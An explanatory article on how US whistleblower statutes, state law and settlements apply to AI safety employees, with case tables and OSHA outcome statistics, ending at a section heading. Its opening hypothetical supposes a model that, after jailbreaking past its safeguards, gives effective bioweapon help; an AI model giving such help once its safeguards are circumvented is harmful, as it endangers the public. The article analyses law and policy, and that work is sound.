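# How AI safety staff use whistleblower law, and what private settlements hide

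## Which laws protect an AI employee who reports a danger

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger through channels that the law recognises. Lawyers call this punishment retaliation, and it can be a dismissal, a demotion or a loss of pay. They call a report that the law covers a "protected disclosure". A worker who proves retaliation can usually get money, and sometimes her old job back. These laws exist because people inside an organisation often learn of a problem first, and fewer of them will speak up if they would lose their livelihood for it.

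The subject reached the AI industry in 2024, when current and former employees of leading developers signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. AI safety staff, meaning employees or contractors of an AI developer whose work includes finding or reducing harm from its systems, tend to have the most to warn about. Few of them have openly relied on a whistleblower statute, and retaliation claims in general end more often in dismissal, withdrawal or private settlement than in a ruling, so there is little public record of how the law works for them. Most of the companies concerned and most of the relevant laws are American.

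### An engineer with a bad test result

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer in California runs tests showing that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompts written to get round its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. Her company plans to release it anyway. She tells her manager, then a regulator, then a journalist, and at some point the company fires her. The test result comes from a hypothetical in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*; the rest is invented.

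No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing or danger. Congress has instead passed protections for one industry or subject at a time, such as railways, food processing, pipelines, nuclear energy and consumer products. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counted at least 18 statutes with such provisions in 2012. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles most of these complaints, now administers more than 20. Tech workers have no statute of their own, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. They have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, chiefly the Occupational Safety and Health Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

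### Telling a manager

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers almost every private employer in the country. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* treats a spoken complaint to a supervisor as protected, even when safety is part of the employee's job. This would help AI safety staff, since an employer might otherwise argue that reporting a danger was just part of their job.

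But the complaint has to concern safety or health at work. A robot arm that could crush a colleague's hand is a workplace hazard, but a chatbot that helps a stranger grow a pathogen very probably doesn't qualify, even though it endangers her colleagues along with everyone else. OSHA does extend the section to hazards facing other firms' workers, and gives the example of a chemical manufacturer's toxicologist who complains that a hazard label lacks required information. A lawyer might try to apply that reasoning to a model sold to laboratories, but relying on it would be risky.

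Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, covers companies with listed shares and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. A report to a supervisor counts here too. The statutory text, on OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* page, limits the subject to mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and other federal law on fraud against shareholders. The engineer's protection would therefore depend on what her company had told its shareholders. A warning that a model could kill people is outside the list, but a report that the company told investors the model passed a test it failed may well be inside it.

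Her protection would also depend on where she works. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and SpaceX listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until next year, according to The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* (2026). An employee who sent the same memo to the same kind of manager could therefore have federal protection at Anthropic and probably none at OpenAI.

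State law fills some of the gaps. California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation of any law, to a government agency or inside the company. In other states, general laws may help if the reported conduct breaks some other state law, according to the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Illinois, where our engineer does not work, goes further and protects an employee with a good-faith belief that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

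Common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, can also protect employees when statutes don't. It typically bars an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. What counts as such a policy varies by state and by judge, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that even a worker with a lawyer often cannot tell in advance whether she will be protected.

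### Telling a regulator

The SEC takes reports of securities violations and OSHA takes reports of workplace hazards, but neither is responsible for overseeing a model that helps with bioweapons. The Institute would like Congress to name an office or a hotline for AI risks. Sarbanes-Oxley allows an employee to report to any federal regulatory or law-enforcement agency or to a member of Congress, but it covers the same limited subjects as it does for internal reports. It therefore doesn't protect a report about danger alone, whether the employee makes it to her manager or to the federal government.

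The engineer faces a further risk if she brings documents, because test results from an unreleased model are quite likely trade secrets, and disclosing them can lead to a civil suit or even prosecution. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover the engineer if she suspects no violation.

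She also signed a nondisclosure agreement when she joined. Courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would do so in her case. SEC rules more clearly protect her ability to report securities violations to the agency, but they do not make a dangerous model a securities violation. The SEC often brings charges against companies whose agreements make no exception for reports to it. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI employees relied on those rules in a letter to the agency, though OpenAI had no listed shares.

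### Telling a journalist

An employee who goes to the press has little legal protection. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to federal agencies, Congress, and supervisors or internal investigators, but does not mention the press. The trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers. Section 11(c) is the most open of these laws to press contact. Based on a 1982 ruling by a federal court in Kansas, OSHA treats contact with the news media about an unsafe workplace condition as protected, but this is of little use to an employee worried about danger to the general public. The First Amendment does not help either, because it restrains the government and not private employers.

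The order of an employee's disclosures matters. A legally protected report stays protected even if she later talks to a newspaper. But the company will then say it fired her over the article, or over the confidential material in it, and she will have to show that the earlier report contributed to the firing.

### Dangerous but legal

Suppose no rule forbids the release. Section 11(c) does not apply because the hazard is not occupational, Sarbanes-Oxley because nobody has deceived investors, and section 1102.5 because there is no violation to report. None of these laws protects an employee who reports the danger, even if it is as grave as those that railway workers or food inspectors report.

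*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may break no law. The report also found that existing whistleblower protections in many sectors focus on lawbreaking. This focus does less harm in a heavily regulated industry, where almost any serious danger also breaks a rule. AI developers have worked under few binding safety rules, so a law that covers only reports of violations gives their employees very little protection.

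By contrast, according to *Whistleblower Protections* (2026), most federal employees may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A civil servant who ran the engineer's test on the same model and got the same result could rely on that statute.

One argument for keeping the private-sector rule narrow is that a court can identify a violation of law, while people in AI disagree sharply about what is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about a frontier model would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers, and that publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help people who want to misuse it.

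Its answer is to protect good-faith reports of substantial and specific danger and, if secrecy is the concern, to limit that protection to reports made to a designated government office. This seems right but incomplete. Illinois and the federal civil service already use a danger standard, and a secure office addresses the worries about poaching and misuse, but it would not protect the engineer when she calls the journalist.

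California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of catastrophic risk at the largest developers. A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### What she would have to prove

Assume now that one of these laws does cover her report. A retaliation claim has four elements, and she needs all of them:

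1. She made a protected disclosure. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she needs a reasonable belief that the conduct was unlawful, so she can be wrong about the fraud and still win.
2. The employer knew about it, or thought it did. OSHA gives the example of a plant manager who hears that someone has complained about missing protective equipment for welders, assumes that it was the plant's only welder, and fires him. Section 11(c) may protect the welder even if he never complained.
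3. The employer took an adverse action against her. Dismissal is the obvious one, and OSHA also lists demotion, blacklisting and denial of overtime. Some tactics fall outside most statutes: the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds names retaliatory investigations, defamation suits and the publication of someone's private details.
4. The disclosure caused the action. This is usually the hardest to show, because employers seldom write it down.

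On causation, and on nearly every other practical point, the two federal laws differ.

| | Section 11(c) | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 30 days | 180 days |
| Causal link | But-for: without the report, no firing | Contributing factor: the report played some part |
| Who can go to court | The Secretary of Labor only | The employee herself, if the Secretary has issued no final decision after 180 days |
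| Remedies | Back pay, compensatory and punitive damages, but no reinstatement while the case is pending | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages, legal costs |

When an employer had mixed motives, the contributing-factor test favors the employee much more than the but-for test does. Once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Under the but-for test, a plausible second reason can defeat her claim. If an engineer copied test results to show a regulator, the company may be able to cite the copying as that reason.

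The right to move a case from the Labor Department to federal court, which lawyers call a kick-out, matters as much. Sarbanes-Oxley lets an employee take a stalled case to a jury. Section 11(c) gives her no such right, so if the department declines to sue, her federal claim ends unless she requests a review within 15 days and OSHA reverses its decision.

The deadlines are short. According to OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint*, time starts to run when the employer retaliates and tells the employee about it. If the company fires the engineer on 1 March, she has until 31 March to file under section 11(c) and until 28 August under Sarbanes-Oxley. Several environmental statutes also allow only 30 days. A federal civil servant can have three years. An employee who has just lost her job and doesn't yet know which law covers her report can easily spend a month finding a lawyer.

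### Where a dispute leaves public view

A case can first end privately before any claim is filed. A company that dismisses someone will often offer a severance agreement, which pays her to release her legal claims. The agreement frequently includes a promise of confidentiality and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company. If the engineer signs, no agency or court opens a file. At OpenAI, until the terms became public in 2024, departing employees who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity.

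If she does not sign, her lawyer will probably begin with a demand letter, which sets out the claim and what she would accept to drop it. The company may pay, or the two sides may go to mediation, where a neutral third person helps them reach a deal and both normally agree to keep the talks confidential. Outsiders might learn that an engineer had left, but they would see none of this.

A complaint to OSHA creates a government record. An employee cannot file it anonymously, and OSHA will tell the company if it investigates. The complaint can end without a finding, because OSHA may help the two sides settle, according to its leaflet on workers' rights (OSHA, 2021).

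Forced arbitration also keeps disputes out of the public courts. Many employment contracts require new employees to agree to take any later dispute to a private arbitrator. There is no jury and usually no public hearing, and the decision may never be published. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an arbitration agreement that predates the dispute cannot be enforced against a claim under the statute, and no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights the statute gives. These protections cover only the Sarbanes-Oxley claim, so if the engineer also sues under state law or the common law, her contract may still send those claims to arbitration.

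Even a lawsuit in open court can end in a private settlement. The complaint is public, and the company's answer usually is too, so anyone can read what the employee alleges and what the company denies. Most of the evidence comes later, when the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses before trial, and they can settle at any point up to judgment. If they do, the court file ends with a short notice of dismissal. The file normally omits the sum and the terms, and no judge or jury will have decided whether the company retaliated.

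## How many AI safety staff are known to have used these laws

Very few AI safety staff are known to have used these laws. The one clear case of a public claim under a whistleblower statute is that of Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the robot maker Figure AI and sued after the company dismissed him. A broader count, covering any employee who raised a safety or integrity concern and then filed something with a court, tribunal or agency, comes to five named people and one anonymous group.

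Gruendel is one of the five. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, sued after he challenged a company paper on using AI to design chips. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* reports that a California judge tentatively refused to throw out his claims. An engineer named Kim has sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The other two appear in case studies from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned insiders. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and later won two legal cases, and Shane Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the anonymous group, OpenAI employees who filed a complaint with the SEC in July 2024.

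Both counts involve judgment calls. Jones asked a regulator to act but claimed nothing for himself, so a count of retaliation claims alone would exclude him. The strict count is a minimum, because the OpenAI complainants have not said publicly what jobs they held.

The table lists these cases alongside people who spoke up without taking any known legal step. It includes only people who worked for an AI developer or tested its models, and who raised a concern about the safety or integrity of its technology or conduct. The concern must have become public between December 2020 and August 2026. This excludes Frances Haugen, whose documents concerned Facebook's social network, and Jack Poulson, who left Google over a censored search engine. The list is not exhaustive. The resignations of autumn 2026 would lengthen it, but would change neither count unless one of those people has also filed something.

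| When | Who | Concern | Route | Known ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Timnit Gebru, Google | Bias and other harms of AI models | Research paper, internal dispute | Left; she said Google fired her, Google said she resigned |
| 2021 | Margaret Mitchell, Google | Similar to Gebru's | Internal | Dismissed; Google cited breaches of its code of conduct |
| 2022 | Satrajit Chatterjee, Google | Claims in a paper on AI chip design | Internal challenge, lawsuit | Dismissed; apparently settled |
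| Late 2022 | Nathan Labenz, outside tester for OpenAI | Weak safeguards on GPT-4 | Report to the board | Removed from the testing programme |
| 2023 | Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | Internal report, US regulators, two legal cases | Won both, with about £10,000 in compensation |
| 2024 | Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised AI images | Internal report, federal agency, Senate | Some safety features changed; he kept his job |
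| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Security | Report to the board | Dismissed; the stated reason was a leak |
| 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Dangers of advanced AI | Resignation, refusal of exit terms | OpenAI backed down on the terms |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Dangers of advanced AI, limits on speaking about them | Open letter | No legal claim known from the letter itself |
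| July 2024 | Unnamed OpenAI employees | Agreements that could deter reports to the SEC | SEC complaint | Unresolved in June 2025 |
| 2025–26 | Robert Gruendel, Figure AI; an engineer named Kim, xAI | Gruendel: injuries from humanoid robots | Lawsuits | Both dismissed before they sued |
| January 2026 | A safety executive, OpenAI | A product launch, child safety | Internal objection | Dismissed; OpenAI alleged sex discrimination, which she denies |

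The outcome of Chatterjee's case is marked "apparently" because AIWI's *AI Companies* does not name the employee involved. It states that Google settled a research-misconduct case it had tried to get dismissed, and the details match Chatterjee's case.

Neither count shows how often AI staff use whistleblower law, because nobody knows how many of them had something to report. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, guesses that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported on a government-commissioned study that found significant worry among lab workers, but a worried worker may not have seen a reportable danger or faced retaliation. The one case in the strict count could mean that almost everyone with a claim stays silent, or that very few people have a claim.

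### Letters and resignations

Most people in the table went to their employer or the public, and never to a court. In the best-known case, Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it, risking about $2 million in vested equity, which according to AIWI was 85% of his family's net worth.

In June 2024 he and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks the group feared were unregulated. They asked the companies for an anonymous process through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

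Six of the thirteen withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who gave his name, even though this route did not require a lawyer.

A letter suited these people's problem because it has no filing deadline and can describe a danger that breaks no law. A retaliation claim mostly compensates the person who brings it, while the signatories wanted the companies to change their behavior. OpenAI dropped its exit terms under media pressure. AIWI also sees Kokotajlo's influence in later whistleblower bills, though it concedes the direct link is unknown.

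However, an employee who resigns usually has no dismissal to challenge. Unless she can show that the company forced her out, she has probably given up her strongest retaliation claim. Public resignation therefore tends to replace a lawsuit. It may also fail to fix the problem. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which the company responds to dissent by dissolving the team in a reorganisation and declaring its work everyone's responsibility.

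AIWI found that all six named whistleblowers it studied got some change at their company. This is weak evidence that going public works, because AIWI picked its 22 published cases (six named and sixteen anonymous) from more than 70, and people who spoke up and changed nothing are much less likely to become case studies. AIWI also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their accounts.

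Anonymous disclosure to journalists now seems to be the more common route. AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases all date from March 2025 to February 2026, and they outnumber the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. These sources may not stay anonymous. One of the sixteen disclosures was that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages to work out which employees had access to the information.

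### What insiders told a survey

AIWI has also asked people inside the frontier companies (those building the most advanced models) why they hold back from raising concerns. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand and act on a concern. Koch gave more results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy their company says it has.

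AIWI does not appear to have published how many people answered, and a unanimous result means little without that number. If Koch rounded 55% to the nearest whole number, there must have been at least 11 respondents. If 11 insiders were drawn at random and all gave the same answer, up to about a quarter of all insiders could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 respondents, that share would fall to about 6%.

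The sample was not random. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company and shared the links through its own network, then added a public call for responses. People who know AIWI, or who answer a public call about whistleblowing, are probably more worried and sceptical than their colleagues. The company links gave some assurance that respondents were real employees, but anyone could forward a link, and the survey collected no names to check.

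The phrase "understood and acted upon" also combines two questions, so someone who expects officials to understand a warning but ignore it would give the same answer as someone who expects them not to understand it. The answers Koch described were collected before California passed SB 53 and before the EU's AI Office opened its reporting channel, so opinions may have changed since.

Recruitment bias weakens some results more than others. People in AIWI's network should be more likely than their colleagues to have heard of a whistleblower support group. If more than 90% of them still could not name one, ignorance across the industry may be at least as bad. The unanimous distrust of government is the result most open to doubt, because a sceptical sample would exaggerate it.

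Some of this may improve with a survey that AIWI was running with Coventry University in 2026. It was open to employees of six companies and included questions that only an insider could answer. AIWI has promised a report.

### Why so few claims

The simplest explanation is that no law applies, which is the reason the signatories of the open letter gave. Lacking a better statute, the people who filed the SEC complaint about OpenAI argued that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public commitments on safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that employees can't use this argument if their company has made no safety promises.

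Still, a gap in the law cannot be the whole explanation. Most leading American developers are in California, where section 1102.5 covers reports of any legal violation. The Institute for Law & AI calls it the most important existing protection for these developers' employees. Koch describes a former Google researcher who had used the word "fraud" in internal emails, which later helped bring him under the law's protection, though he had not planned it. Other employees may have reported something illegal without describing it in terms a lawyer could use.

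This suggests that ignorance is a second cause, and some direct evidence supports this. Wilson and colleagues report that one employee said in AIWI's survey that they knew of no government channel and believed using one would have breached confidentiality agreements. That belief was at least partly wrong, since federal law limits what such agreements can forbid. The same Google researcher found a suitable lawyer only because a friend happened to know one.

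Companies have done little to help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports answers collected from companies by November 2025. OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy late that year. But most of the survey evidence concerns company policies and support groups, and an engineer could be unaware of both while still knowing that she can sue.

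Fear of retaliation is easier to document than use of these laws. Most OpenAI staff work at will, which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer notes that they could lose large future payouts. One survey respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and such consequences are hard to prove in court. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken training on the internal whistleblowing process, which would deter the people who most needed it.

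Krupski's case suggests that the fear is reasonable. He won twice and received about £10,000, and AIWI says he remains unemployed. Someone who risked millions of dollars in equity at a frontier company would be far worse off even after a complete legal victory on those terms. Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Koch spoke, makes a similar point about his own removal from GPT-4 testing. He says he found it easier to take his concerns to OpenAI's board because his income did not depend on the company and he held no equity in it.

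A more encouraging possibility is that companies fix the problems. Koch says insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind still tended to believe that their employers would deal with glaring failures. He also mentions a frontier company whose monitoring was broken for three or four weeks after a major release before the company restored it. If an engineer had reported that fault and seen it fixed, she would have had no reason to sue, and nobody outside the company would have heard of her.

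How often internal reporting succeeds is unknown. About three-quarters of whistleblowers who received SEC awards had first raised the matter internally, according to the agency's 2021 report, which AIWI cites. All six of the whistleblowers AIWI names had done the same. Because all these people eventually reported outside their companies, their cases show how common it is to try internal channels, but not how often those channels succeed. Companies could supply the missing figures, but AIWI found that no major AI developer publishes data on the outcomes of internal reports. By comparison, slightly more than half of about 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published whistleblowing statistics.

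The last possible explanation is that companies settle before anyone files. This is plausible, since a company facing a strong claim has good reason to pay early, and a dismissed employee with legal bills has good reason to accept. There is almost no direct evidence either way, because a successful early settlement leaves none. Outsiders can connect Google's apparent settlement with Chatterjee to a dispute only because he had already sued.

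The evidence best supports gaps in the law and fear of the personal consequences as explanations for the missing claims. These reinforce each other, because an employee will take a larger risk if she knows a statute covers her. Ignorance of the law probably adds to both. Concerns fixed internally and early settlements could each account for a large share of the missing claims or almost none.

If the lack of a suitable law was the main obstacle to claims by safety staff in California, claims should become more common now that SB 53 exists. If they do not, fear and ignorance will look more important. This is only a partial test because it misses claims that nobody makes public.

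### Uses that leave no public trace

Koch thinks the SEC has protected whistleblowers' anonymity well, which makes tips to it nearly impossible for outsiders to count. An AI employee could have given the agency documents two years ago without her employer or closest colleagues knowing. The July 2024 OpenAI complaint became public, but there may be others. The EU's AI Office now takes reports too, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might prefer to report there if their own government lacks the expertise.

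Any of AIWI's sixteen groups of anonymous press sources could also include someone who tipped off a regulator. Such a tip uses whistleblower law in a broad sense, because the law protects the person who makes it. That person has a retaliation claim only if the employer finds out about the tip and punishes them for it.

Most arbitrations are also hidden from the public. Outsiders know about one involving Meta because Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy, published a book about the company, and Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. An engineer who lost her job after a safety complaint and went to arbitration would not have that publicity. Unless she or the company chose to talk, she would appear in neither count, whether she won or lost.

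## How retaliation claims end in the US Labor Department and British tribunals

When an employee of an AI company files a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, the case at least enters the statistics. OSHA publishes yearly counts of how these claims end under each statute it enforces. The counts don't separate out AI companies, but they are the best guide to what such an employee can expect. OSHA formally found retaliation in only about 1 in 160 of the cases it closed in fiscal 2023. How often employers actually retaliated is much harder to work out, mainly because roughly a quarter of the cases settled.

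### From complaint to outcome

Most complaints to OSHA never become cases. An investigator first checks whether the complaint arrived in time, falls under one of the statutes and alleges every element of a claim. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened cases on (docketed) 3,352, or about 24%. Some of the others belonged with a different agency, and OSHA has redesigned its online form to redirect people who file in the wrong place. If the engineer with the bioweapon result reported only the danger, her complaint would probably be rejected at this stage and left out of OSHA's outcome figures.

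Once it opens a case, OSHA asks the company for a written response and lets the employee rebut it. Interviews, a document review and sometimes mediation usually follow, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. The investigator then writes up the evidence and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. If there is, OSHA records a merit finding.

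When the Labor Department finds merit in a retaliation complaint under section 11(c), the case goes to the department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the department issues its own findings, and either side can object and request a hearing before an administrative law judge, under the procedures in OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022).

OSHA sorts closed cases into six outcomes. The latest year on OSHA's data page in May 2026 was still fiscal 2023:

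| Outcome | Meaning | All statutes | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated | 23 (0.6%) | 2 (1.8%) |
| Settled | The two sides reached a deal through OSHA | 509 (13.9%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Settled other | Probably a deal the two sides made themselves | 359 (9.8%) | 13 (11.4%) |
| Dismissed | OSHA rejected the complaint | 2,154 (59.0%) | 73 (64.0%) |
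| Withdrawn | The employee dropped the complaint | 562 (15.4%) | 10 (8.8%) |
| Kick-out | The employee moved the case to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 12 (10.5%) |
| Total | | 3,649 | 114 |

OSHA can dismiss a complaint because it found no retaliation, but also because the complaint came too late or left out a required element, or because the employee stopped responding. An engineer whose boss openly fired her for a safety report could be among the 2,154 dismissals because she filed one day after a 30-day deadline. Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret, since some employees will have realised that their claim was weak, while others will have found a new job or run out of patience.

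The meaning of "settled other" is less certain than the rest. According to the trade publication Safety News Alert, OSHA uses it for a settlement reached after a case was referred to another authority. But OSHA's manual has separate recording rules for settlements that OSHA arranges and those that employer and employee write themselves, which suggests that these private settlements make up most of the category. If so, they are especially common under Sarbanes-Oxley, where the category accounts for 124 of the 156 settlements between fiscal 2018 and 2023, compared with about half of settlements under all statutes. OSHA still has to review the terms of private settlements.

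OSHA docketed 3,243 cases in fiscal 2023 and completed 3,649, because it was also clearing cases from earlier years. Some sources, particularly commentary on the department's budget, give 3,243 as the year's total. Outcome rates have to be based on completed cases. Dividing the 2,154 dismissals by 3,243 would give a dismissal rate of 66% instead of 59%. The 3,243 figure is also easy to confuse with the 3,245 cases OSHA completed in fiscal 2025, a year for which its budget document gives no outcomes.

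With only 114 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in a year, two or three can noticeably shift a percentage, so totals over several years are more reliable. From fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA closed 803 of these cases. It dismissed 466 (58%), recorded 156 settlements (19%) and found merit in 9 (1%). Employees withdrew 83 (10%) and took 89 (11%) to federal court. Sarbanes-Oxley cases made up only 4% of OSHA's caseload in those years, but more than a quarter of the cases that employees moved to federal court. Section 11(c) cases, which make up most of the caseload, accounted for none of those moves because the law gives employees no right to take them there.

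### What happens to a hundred claims

The longer record, from 2005 to 2014, looks much the same. According to figures in Safety News Alert, OSHA dismissed 58% of claims and found merit in 2%. Employees withdrew 16%, settled 22% (15% in the main settlement category and 7% in the other) and took 1% to court. The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding.

OSHA therefore decided 60 of the 100, and the employee won 2 of those 60, or about 3%. But OSHA counts 24 of the 100 as positive outcomes for the employee, because it includes settlements as well as merit findings. Both the 3% win rate among decided cases and the 24% rate of positive outcomes among all cases are accurate, but they would give readers very different impressions of the system.

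We can't tell from either number how many of the employers retaliated. If OSHA was right about every claim it decided, and we leave aside the claims that employees withdrew or took to court, then between 2 and 24 of the 100 employers retaliated, depending on how many of the 22 settled claims involved real retaliation. OSHA made no finding on those 22 claims, so its figures cannot narrow the range.

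The upper limit rises to 41 if it includes every employee who withdrew a complaint or went to court, since some of them had probably suffered retaliation. Counting wrongly dismissed complaints would raise it further. These numbers also cover only people whose complaints passed screening, and their claims may have been stronger or weaker than those of people who stayed silent.

### Why decided claims are a poor sample

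About 3% of decided claims succeeded, but settled claims might have succeeded at a different rate. "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984), by the lawyer George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein, explains why. In its model, the two sides choose which disputes to fight depending on how strong each thinks the claim is, so settled claims need not resemble decided ones.

A dismissed employee might have a claim worth $400,000 if she wins, which both sides think is 70% likely. A trial would cost each side $60,000 more than a settlement. She therefore expects to gain $220,000 from a trial (70% of $400,000, minus $60,000), and the company expects to lose $340,000 (the same $280,000, plus $60,000). Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a trial, so they should settle, and no court will rule on her claim even though it is strong.

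Suppose she still thinks her chance of winning is 70%, but the company thinks it is 35%. She won't accept less than $220,000 and the company won't offer more than $200,000, so they go to trial. In general, the two sides go to trial when the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the combined extra cost of a trial. Here the gap multiplied by the stake is $140,000, and the extra cost is $120,000.

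Gaps this large are most likely when the claim is borderline. If an email says "fire her for going to the regulator", both sides can see who will win. Priest and Klein concluded that trials would consist mostly of borderline cases, and that plaintiffs would win around half of them if both sides had the same amount at stake. This would hold whether most of the underlying claims were good or bad. The cases that reach a decision are therefore an unrepresentative sample, which lawyers and economists call a selection effect.

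Employees win far fewer than half of the claims that OSHA decides. One likely reason is that OSHA decides complaints by default. An employee can leave a weak complaint with an investigator at little cost, whereas taking it to trial would be expensive, so many weak complaints stay with OSHA until it dismisses them.

The two sides also seldom have the same amount at stake. A merit finding can encourage other employees to come forward, so a company may pay much more than a claim is worth to avoid one. Priest and Klein recognised that the side with more to lose will settle more of the cases it expects to lose, which lowers the other side's success rate in the cases that remain. This should apply especially to an AI developer that presents itself to investors and governments as the careful one. A low rate of merit findings against such companies would therefore be weak evidence that they treat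 their safety staff well.

### Why employers settle so often

Employers might settle because they know they retaliated and expect to lose. They might also pay small sums to get rid of weak claims, or both sides might want to avoid the cost and delay of litigation. Each explanation can be true of different cases, but it matters a good deal which is most common.

The Labor Department's inspector general, who audits its programmes, reviewed investigations from the year to October 2009 and found that settlements were generally minimal, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. That seems to favour the second reading, although a small settlement can also be full back pay, for example when a warehouse worker loses her job and finds another three weeks later. It would be more useful to compare each settlement with what the employee had lost, but OSHA's tables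 do not include that comparison.

From fiscal 2018 to 2023, 19% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases settled, compared with 27% under section 11(c), even though Sarbanes-Oxley has an easier test of causation and gives employees access to a jury. This seems to count against the idea that employers mostly settle strong claims, since we might then expect more settlements under laws that favour employees. However, the Sarbanes-Oxley figure leaves out cases that settled after the employee had moved to federal court. If all 89 cases that moved there eventually settled, the rate would rise to 31%, so the comparison can't show whether employers mostly settle strong claims.

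OSHA made 44 merit findings in fiscal 2018 and 23 in fiscal 2023, although it closed more cases in the later year. The share of claims that settled barely changed, rising from 23% to 24%. Most employers who settled were probably worried about legal bills or a later lawsuit. If they had mainly feared a merit finding, settlements should have become less common as those findings became rarer. Employers may instead have got better at spotting the claims they would lose, but this seems less likely.

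Delay also gives employees a reason to settle. The average case still open in fiscal 2025 was 151 days old, down from 187 the year before. Someone who has been out of work for five months may accept a modest offer even if her claim is strong.

Cost and delay therefore probably account for more of the settlements than either of the other two explanations. The strength of a claim still matters, because a company that wants to avoid a fight will pay more to avoid one it expects to lose. A settlement that is large compared with the employee's losses is some evidence that she had a strong case.

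Even the size of a settlement can mislead when the claimant worked in AI. Suppose a researcher loses $5 million in equity when her company fires her, and everyone agrees that she has a 5% chance of winning it back. Her claim is very weak, but its expected value is $250,000, and the company might pay that or more to avoid a trial. If the figure leaked, it would look like an admission of wrongdoing. The public couldn't infer anything from the settlement without knowing how much she had lost.

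### How far to trust a dismissal

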